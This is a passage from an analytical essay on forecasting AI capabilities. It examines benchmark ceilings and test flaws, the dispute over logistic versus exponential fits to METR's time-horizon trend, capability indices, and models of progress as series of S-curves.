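| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

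The dates for the first two tests assume the best set-up. On RE-Bench, a score of 1.0 matches a human expert, and scores can go higher. Pimpale and colleagues set its ceiling at 1.67, the average of the RE-Bench creators' estimates of the best achievable results.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for new models, rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The forecast of 87% was about six points too high, which is within the typical error in the hindcasts. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low, because their method ignored the gains from letting models use more computing power per answer.

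The date forecasts are much less precise. Even with a fixed ceiling, the interval is almost two years wide for SWE-bench Verified, three for Cybench and nearly eight for RE-Bench, where the forecast used scores from only eight models. All the distributions have a longer tail toward later dates. The time needed to reach a target is the remaining distance divided by the slope, so underestimating the slope moves the date further than overestimating it by the same amount.

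### When correct answers fail the test

The true maximum on SWE-bench Verified may be well below 100%. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

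If no honest solution could pass those 82 problems and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The forecast of 87% would then have been unreachable, and the best score of 80.9% would be only 2.7 points below the ceiling.

The choice of ceiling also changes the apparent speed of progress. On a logistic curve with ceiling L, ln(score/(L − score)) rises in a straight line. Between 62.2% and the forecast of 87%, it rises by 1.4 if L is 100%. Between 62.2% and the actual 80.9%, it rises by 0.95 if L is 100%, but by 2.3 if L is 83.6%. Progress on the sound problems may therefore have been faster than the raw scores suggest.

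But 83.6% isn't a firm limit either, because models can pass a flawed test if they have seen the answer. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, and linked it to a later release of the software. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

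A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, has similar flaws. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use it. The broken tasks would limit scores to about 70% if they were all impossible, but some have tests so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Subtracting a benchmark's error rate from 100% therefore doesn't reliably give its ceiling.

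Uncertainty about the ceiling affects forecasts least when the target is well below 100%. If a score rises from 40% to 60% in a year, it reaches 80% after another 1.2 years with a ceiling of 100%, 1.4 years with 92% and 1.6 years with 88%. It reaches 90% after another 2.2 years with a ceiling of 100% and 3.6 years with 92%, but never with 88%.

### Scores against training compute

A forecaster can also let the data choose the ceiling. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this for the upper edge of benchmark scores, meaning the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute don't exceed. Their formula is

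upper edge = y₀ + Lσ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of operations in the model's initial training, and y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve. The ceiling, y₀ + L, is fitted, with a maximum of 100%. The models had received different kinds of further training, so models with similar compute can have very different scores.

Zhang and colleagues divided thousands of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

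That result is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The share can't exceed 100%, so a curve that was much too high would also pass. Zhang and colleagues used a second measure that penalises high curves, but it penalises low ones 49 times as heavily. They also tested only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so the results don't show whether the curve's upper part can be extrapolated. The sigmoid's error in coverage averaged 2.2 percentage points across the six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

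A longer check used about 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks. The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where the upper edge kept rising. In a separate analysis by model size, the upper edge for models with 13 billion parameters rose over the whole period from 3% to 94% on this test and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge.

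An early curve for mathematics would have shown what models could do with the training methods of the time, and its ceiling would have been too low for later methods. Even a stable curve only predicts the score for a given amount of compute, so predicting when models will reach that score also requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

When models approach the maximum on one benchmark, harder ones can still tell them apart. Ho and colleagues use this to build a capability index that doesn't stop at any single test's ceiling. Their full equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

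score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and it is lower if the benchmark's tasks vary widely in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the tests, but the overlaps make the tests comparable. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B put all three tests on the same scale. The data can't determine the scale's unit, since doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the slope of WinoGrande to 1.

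Suppose two tests both have a slope of 3, with difficulties of 1 and 2.5. In a year of typical progress, a model's capability rises from 2 to 2.55. Its score on the easier test barely changes, from 95% to 99%, while its score on the harder one rises from 18% to 54%.

This equation also converts a capability forecast into dates for individual benchmarks. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, scores on a test with a slope of 3 take 2.7 years to rise from 10% to 90%. An error of 0.55 units in the test's estimated difficulty shifts all the dates by a year. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them and most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. If so, the equation would forecast the rise in scores on a hard new test later than it actually happens.

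### The three-year extrapolation

The 95% interval for the rate of progress is 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. Ho and colleagues extended the line by three years, to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, and converted this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. By their formula, the ends of that interval are about 440 and 5,000 hours, so each week is 168 hours long. In 40-hour working weeks, the interval would be 11 to 125 weeks. The uncertainty in the rate of progress is enough to explain the interval's whole width, so the interval doesn't allow for a change in the trend or for errors in the conversion to time horizons.

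Newer models allow an early check. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One original unit is therefore about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. At that pace, the top score would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 161 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. No later model in the data scored higher, but gaps of two or three months between records are common.

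The forecast has done well so far, but it has only been tested over its first ten months. A straight-line forecast can also be wrong when scores have no ceiling. Epoch AI finds that the leading score rose by 6 points a year among models without extended reasoning, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024. Extending the slower line to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, almost 19 points too low. The size of the error depends on which models the fit includes. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation from all the leading models released before September 2024 only slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

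Epoch AI's current trend gives a score of 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval combines 500 bootstrap refits with the scatter of models around the line, and it assumes the line stays straight.

### What an unbounded index loses

A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified means that a system passed the tests for four out of five problems. A score of 160 on the index has no such meaning by itself, so Epoch AI interprets it by converting it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, each of which has a maximum.

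The index also lacks a known ceiling, which was the only thing the forecaster knew for certain. If AI capability has a limit, the forecaster can't infer it from the index's scale or from a straight line through past scores. The index could show a slowdown once it happened, but only if some benchmarks were still hard enough to separate the leading models. METR has the same shortage of hard tasks when it measures time horizons.

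Past values of the index can change too, because Epoch AI re-estimates all of them whenever it adds data. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.1 in the September data. This change is small, but a forecaster scoring an old prediction has to decide which version of the index to use.

Two models with the same overall capability score can also differ in particular skills, and so be useful for different things. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its score implied, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images.

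The biggest loss may be the connection to practical work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons extrapolated from index scores greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The formula of Ho and colleagues converts Claude Fable 5's score into a time horizon of about 21 hours, although this extrapolates beyond the models they used to fit it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success rate in October 2026 at 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Both rates rose quickly, but someone relying on the index would have expected agents to already be able to do much longer tasks.

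## The dispute over METR's time-horizon trend

METR's time horizon has no maximum, so a forecaster who expects it to level off has to estimate a ceiling from past growth or argue for one on other grounds. In February 2026, three researchers fitted a logistic curve to METR's measurements and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. Within months, new AI systems passed the curve's ceiling.

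### Two curves through the same data

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to more than an hour and a half for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds four times out of five, was four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same pace. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, and both fitted much worse than the exponential.

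METR rejected a logistic curve because it saw no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling. That is a good reason not to forecast a plateau from these data. But the early part of a logistic curve is nearly exponential, so a close exponential fit is no evidence against a ceiling far above the latest measurements.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania, disputes METR's reading of the trend. They fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Their fit puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper, whereas METR had reported that such a fit puts it far in the future.

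The paper's text doesn't state the ceiling, but we can estimate it from measurements on either side of the inflection point in June 2025. According to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. The curve therefore passes through roughly 100 minutes in June. A logistic is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes.

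### Why the errors are not comparable

Ge and colleagues compare their curves by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the measured and fitted horizons. The last column of this table gives the square root of that error. The two-part models multiply a base model's ability by the gain from training it to reason.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 | 5 minutes |
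| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic has by far the smallest error, but it had an advantage because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise the error shown in the table. METR chose its exponential to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 20% error the same weight for every system. The table's errors are in minutes, so systems with the longest horizons count far more. A 20% error for GPT-5, whose horizon is 137 minutes, counts about 17 million times as much as a 20% error for GPT-2.

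When error is measured in minutes, a curve can therefore fit the early data badly while adding little to the total error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives OpenAI's o1 a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. A logistic curve through that point, with a ceiling of 200 minutes and its inflection point on 6 June 2025, puts GPT-4 at 25 seconds instead of 4 minutes and GPT-2 at 0.3 milliseconds instead of 2 seconds. Together, these two misses add only about 1 to the mean squared error, although the GPT-2 value is too low by a factor of more than 6,000.

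The last row of the table also shows how much the fitting method matters. A two-part model made of exponentials can reproduce any simple exponential by setting the gain from reasoning to zero, so if both curves had been fitted to minimise squared error in minutes, the two-part model's error could not exceed that of METR's exponential, yet it is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the systems' successes and failures on individual tasks, which is yet another criterion.

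Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length. A 20-minute error is trivial for a system with a 12-hour horizon but enormous for one with a 4-minute horizon.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They also accept that data alone can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. But they make stronger claims elsewhere, writing in the abstract that the data don't support exponential growth even over shorter periods and describing progress in the conclusion as "plateauing or possibly linear".

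### Models released after the fit

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. This is 89 minutes above the logistic's ceiling, and missing this one measurement by that much would raise the curve's mean squared error from 27 to more than 500. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so the true horizon could still have been below the ceiling.

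Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, provided stronger evidence because its whole interval, 5 to 66 hours, is above the 200-minute ceiling. METR had switched to a larger set of tasks by then, so the interval and the ceiling aren't on exactly the same scale. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates for older models generally fall within the old intervals. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion gives 4.4 hours, still below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6.

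In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's time horizon at roughly 16 hours, almost five times the original ceiling.

The 80% horizon had looked even more like a plateau in late 2025. It was 20 minutes for o3 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos a few months later.

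Exponential forecasts were also too low, but by less. Starting from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives 5.5 hours by early February 2026. A doubling time of 131 days, which fits the data since 2023, gives 7.9 hours. Both figures are inside the interval for Opus 4.6 but well below the estimate of 12 hours. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend up to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos came close to that by May.

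Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranked the Pennsylvania paper first in the "hall of fame" of mistaken S-curves, ahead of the solar and birth-rate projections. He argues that anyone who expects AI progress to stop short of some level should explain what will stop it, for example with a model of how data centres will grow and algorithms will improve.

The criticism of the single logistic is fair, because Ge and colleagues gave no independent reason for a limit near 200 minutes. But Alexander describes the curve as the paper's prediction of the likely future, while Ge and colleagues called both a plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

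### The two-part model

The two-part model with S-curves needs a separate assessment because its forecasts stay close to METR's long-run trend until about 3 July 2026 and flatten only after that. The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos were above both the model's forecasts and the trend, so they don't support one over the other.

The fitted dates limit how much growth the model allows. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Each part is at half its maximum at its inflection point, so after June 2026 each could at most double. Together they could raise the horizon by less than a factor of four.

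METR's long-run trend is at about 4 hours in mid-2026 and reaches one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. The two-part model's ceiling is therefore no more than about 17 hours, and closer to 8 if base models had almost stopped improving by mid-2026. Mythos already had a time horizon of about 16 hours, so the model's fitted ceiling looks too low. But the estimate for Mythos is uncertain, and a firm conclusion requires results from later systems.

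In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, the update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still growing exponentially. This counts against a general plateau in the second half of 2026.

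The systems did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar division in earlier data. Progress had sped up on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. Progress on them could therefore be exponential while progress elsewhere is slower.

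### How reliable the horizons are

METR has few tasks hard enough to test the strongest systems. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. METR now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until May. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

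The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem for estimating a higher ceiling than for rejecting the 200-minute one. METR has enough tasks on both sides of 200 minutes to tell whether a system has passed that level, but too few long tasks to tell whether a system's horizon is 20 hours or 60.

Errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact, are another source of doubt. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in these times, which widened the intervals for individual systems by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

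The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. It also raises the fitted ceiling by that factor, so Opus 4.6 would still be above the ceiling after a correction. A bias that grows with task length could change the doubling time. Such a bias would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

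In an October 2026 reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. They re-estimated the time horizons of systems in that range, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. But the fits for the strongest systems barely changed, and the disputed inflection point, at about 100 minutes, is well above that range.

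Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system an ability score that doesn't need converting into human time. After rescaling, the scores of the leading systems almost exactly match the logarithms of METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The steady rise on METR's plot therefore isn't just a result of the flat stretch. They say they don't challenge the exponential growth.

### Tasks inside AI companies

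Naam objects that METR's tasks, unlike most real work, have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale, extrapolated from capability-index scores, are about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

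Part of this gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR mostly times skilled contractors who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming tasks, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's figures refer to the time its own researchers would need, this difference could shrink the gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The rest could come from messier tasks or errors in the extrapolation.

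A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam argues that this gap is widening. At 80% success, task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

The success rates that OpenAI reports for longer tasks give a different impression. In March, the rates were 23% for tasks of two to four hours and 13% for tasks of four to eight hours, a gap of 0.69 in log-odds. In October, they were 46% and 35%, a gap of 0.46. Each gap shows how much harder a task becomes when its length doubles. Over the seven months, the log-odds for the shorter tasks rose by 1.05, equivalent to 1.5 to 2.3 doublings in task length. The doubling time was therefore roughly three to five months, similar to METR's recent trend.

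This is a rough calculation from two dates, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. It also implies that in October the agents had a 50% chance of success on tasks of a little over two hours, which is still below 200 minutes. The single logistic's ceiling is wrong for METR's tasks, but OpenAI's agents had not yet passed it on the company's own research tasks.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

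METR also studied whether AI is speeding up AI development. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had access to results from unreleased models. Progress on Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR widened the range to 1.3–3 after allowing for other uncertainties. If the link between index scores and time horizons stayed the same, progress 1.9 times as fast would nearly halve the horizon's doubling time.

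The unreleased models affect the result. The estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the data from public models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. A single jump would raise the level of the index without making later progress faster.

METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but considers that share very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors.

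Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal and says researchers at both organisations are unsure how to interpret much of the removed material. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

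The timing of the acceleration matters more to the dispute about a plateau than its cause. The study covers models built up to October 2026, by which time the two-part model's forecast has begun to flatten, but METR found faster progress. METR also saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

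### Ceilings that remain possible

The new measurements rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes on METR's tasks, but they don't show that the horizon can grow forever. The next table assumes a doubling time of 131 days far below the ceiling and shows how much logistic curves with higher ceilings would have slowed by the time the horizon reached 16 hours, roughly that of Mythos.

| Ceiling | Growth rate left at 16 hours | Doubling time at 16 hours |
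|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | 50% | 262 days |
| 64 hours | 75% | 175 days |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 90% | 145 days |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 99% | 132 days |

With a ceiling of 32 hours, growth would already have slowed by half, which the run of high results in early 2026 makes unlikely. The other ceilings are hard to exclude. For Opus 4.6 alone, the top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, so a change in the doubling time from 131 to 175 days could easily go undetected in METR's data. The longer tasks in the November update will help, but a ceiling of 2,000 hours would not slow growth by even a fifth until horizons reached 400 hours.

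## AI progress modelled as a series of S-curves

Even if every technique levels off, new techniques may take over and keep overall AI capability rising. Airspeed records show how such a series of S-curves can continue and how it can end.

Propeller planes raised the official record from 275 km/h in 1920 to 755 km/h in 1939. They were close to their limit by then, and the fastest piston-engined plane since has reached only about 855 km/h in level flight. A 1939 forecast that aircraft speeds would level off near 850 km/h would have held only for propeller planes, because a jet reached 976 km/h in 1945. Jets then raised the record by an average of 6.5% a year, to 3,332 km/h in 1965. At that pace it would have reached about 6,800 km/h by July 1976, but it reached 3,530 km/h that month and has not risen since.

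Astral Codex Ten divides this history into three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, and attributes the halt to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. The X-15 rocket plane had already flown faster, reaching 7,274 km/h in 1967, but the record covers only air-breathing engines. The ceiling therefore depended on budgets and the definition of the record as well as on physics.

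### A product of logistics

The two-part model in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* is a series with two members. Its formula for the time horizon is

horizon = A × B(t) × (1 + C × R(t))

B is base ability and R is reasoning ability, both logistic curves that rise from 0 to 1. A and C are constants. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. Ge and colleagues argue that larger models and more data raised base ability until the cost became prohibitive, and that reasoning training, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, then kept progress going. They multiply the two parts because reasoning can't work without a strong base model, though they say this assumption still needs testing. The fitted inflection points are in November 2024 for B and June 2026 for R.

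They also prove a theorem about a simpler product, which has k logistic factors with evenly spaced inflection points:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the standard logistic function, x is time and the spacing α is at least 2. The theorem describes three phases:

- Up to x = 0, f grows like e^(kx), to within a factor of five.
- Between the first and last inflection points, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).
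- From the last inflection point onwards, f lies between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

The result follows from the proportional growth rate of each factor, 1 − σ, which falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' rates, so total growth starts near k and falls by about 1 as each factor saturates. With three factors and α = 6, the total rate is 3.0 at x = 0, 2.0 at x = 9, 1.0 at x = 15 and 0.05 at x = 21.

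Like a single logistic, this product can only slow down on a logarithmic plot. Ge and colleagues call the middle phase "squared exponential growth", which sounds faster than exponential growth but is slower. The theorem also makes the odd assumption that every factor, including those for new techniques, grows at nearly its full rate from the start. For AI, this would mean that reasoning training was already contributing almost fully to growth in 2019, five years before o1-preview.

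### How a new technique can speed up growth

The fitted model avoids this problem by adding 1 to the reasoning term. While C × R is far below 1, the bracket stays close to 1 and reasoning has almost no effect. Once C × R is no longer small, total growth can speed up.

In a made-up example, base ability initially grows at a rate of 1 a year and reaches its inflection point in year 5. Reasoning ability has a growth rate of 2 and reaches its inflection point in year 8. C is 99, so reasoning eventually multiplies the total by 100.

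| Year | Growth rate from base ability | Growth rate from reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The growth rate falls until about year 4, doubles by year 7 and is close to zero by year 10. In year 7, when progress looks fastest on a logarithmic plot, the total is already within a factor of nine of its ceiling. A recent acceleration therefore doesn't rule out a plateau soon afterwards.

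Real data show a speed-up. Epoch AI found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best fit three of its four measures. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then progressed two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit about as well, so the shape of the speed-up is unclear. The data also can't isolate reasoning as the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer over the same few months.

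Reasoning's contribution to proportional growth peaks ln(1 + C)/(2k) years before R's inflection point, where k is now R's growth rate. In the example, this is 1.2 years. In the model Ge and colleagues fitted, that contribution would therefore have been falling since before June 2026. Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement in November, which suggests that reasoning has more left to contribute than the fit implied or that something else has begun to contribute.

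### A sum of logistics

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, add the waves instead of multiplying them:

total = a₀ + the sum over all waves of aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave has a ceiling aᵢ, a date of fastest growth mᵢ and a width wᵢ, which is larger for slower waves. Three waves were fitted to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and a single wave was fitted to the cumulative number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023.

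| Data | Fastest growth | Ceiling of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 1957 | 15 |
| AI systems | 1993 | 63 |
| AI systems | 2024 | 1,665 |
| AI papers | 2024 | 389,000 |

Jin and colleagues treat a wave as finished two standard deviations after its midpoint, when it has reached 97% of its ceiling. By this measure, the current wave ends in 2040 for the systems and 2036 for the papers. They conclude that it will fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental innovation, and that runaway AI progress is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

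But neither dataset measures capability. GPT-2 and GPT-5 would each add one to a count of systems, although GPT-5 can do tasks thousands of times longer. A company can also improve its models without adding to the number of papers. If developers built fewer but much stronger systems, the count of systems would level off while capability kept rising.

The ceilings are doubtful even as forecasts of the counts. Both datasets end in 2023 and both fits put the fastest growth in 2024, as usually happens when a logistic is fitted too early. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to the systems built by universities, by companies and by the two together. In 2023 these three curves add up to about 770 systems, the same as the curve for the total. But their ceilings add up to about 1,260, while the ceiling for the total is about 1,740, almost 40% higher.

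The three-wave model explains 99.96% of the variation in the number of systems, compared with 94.5% for an exponential. But a formula from research on financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, explains 99.95%, and the two are practically tied on a standard score that penalises extra parameters (168.6 and 168.9). The close fit therefore doesn't show that the three-wave model is right. *Two-parameter superposable S-curves* (2025) shows that fits improve as more curves are added to a sum, and mentions a fit of 11 S-curves to the growth of one man. This flexibility helps to describe past waves but gives no information about the next one.

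### The number of waves still to come

In a model with several waves, the ceiling depends on waves that haven't started. Jin and colleagues expect a fourth wave to emerge before the third is exhausted, but they give no date for it and leave it out of their forecast. In their fit, the 1993 wave's ceiling is about 4 times the 1957 wave's, and the 2024 wave's ceiling is 26 times the 1993 wave's. If the fourth wave's ceiling were 4 to 26 times the third's, it would add 7,000 to 44,000 systems to a forecast total of 1,740.

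Ge and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their model. In it, progress levels off unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether to expect one. They interpret METR's exponential as a forecast that breakthroughs will keep coming. Measurements of capability can't show which view is right, because a technique nobody has invented yet has no effect on today's scores.

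In the next example, three forecasters disagree only about future techniques. Capability is 1 today, and existing techniques will raise it toward 4 along the logistic curve 4/(1 + 3e^(−2t)), with t in years. Each new technique multiplies capability by 1 + 15σ(3(t − m)), where m is its midpoint, so its multiplier eventually approaches 16. One forecaster assumes no new techniques, another assumes midpoints in years 5, 10 and so on, and the third assumes midpoints in years 3, 6, 9 and so on.

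| New techniques | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
| One every five years | 2.8 | 34 | 544 |
| One every three years | 3.0 | 109 | 16,200 |

After a year the forecasts are within 4% of one another, but after ten years they differ by a factor of about 4,000. The size of each wave matters as much as the timing. If each new technique eventually multiplied capability by 4 instead of 16, the last forecast for year 10 would be about 250.

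A forecaster could assume that techniques will keep arriving at their past rate, but that rate depends on what counts as a new technique. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists these landmarks on the way to current language models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with several layers, in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017
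- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- reasoning in 2024

The list has three entries after 2010, or about one every five years, and five after the 1950s, or about one every 14 years. If new techniques arrive at random, the chance of none in the next ten years is 14% at the faster rate and 49% at the slower one. Jin and colleagues found waves more than 30 years apart, and at that rate the next would peak in the 2050s. Modis points out that a large S-curve can be divided into a series of smaller ones, so there may be no single correct count of curves.

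Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for cases where the forecaster knows nothing else. Under this rule, the median remaining wait equals the wait so far. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important invention is another nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. By the same formula, the chance of waiting more than ten years is 47%. For the overall trend of AI progress, which the earlier essay dates from 2019, the rule gives a median of seven more years and a 41% chance of at least ten.

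Treating arrivals as random also makes the ten-year band very wide. If a new technique arrives every five years on average, the 80% band for the number of arrivals in ten years runs from zero to four. If each technique has taken full effect by then, capability in the example is between 4 and about 260,000. A forecaster who fixes the number of arrivals in advance leaves out this uncertainty.

The past rate may also change. Good ideas may become harder to find, but Astral Codex Ten argues that growing numbers of researchers usually offset this, and that AI systems will soon contribute to the research too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using its strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR estimates that progress has become 1.9 times as fast, which suggests a much smaller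 effect on results so far.

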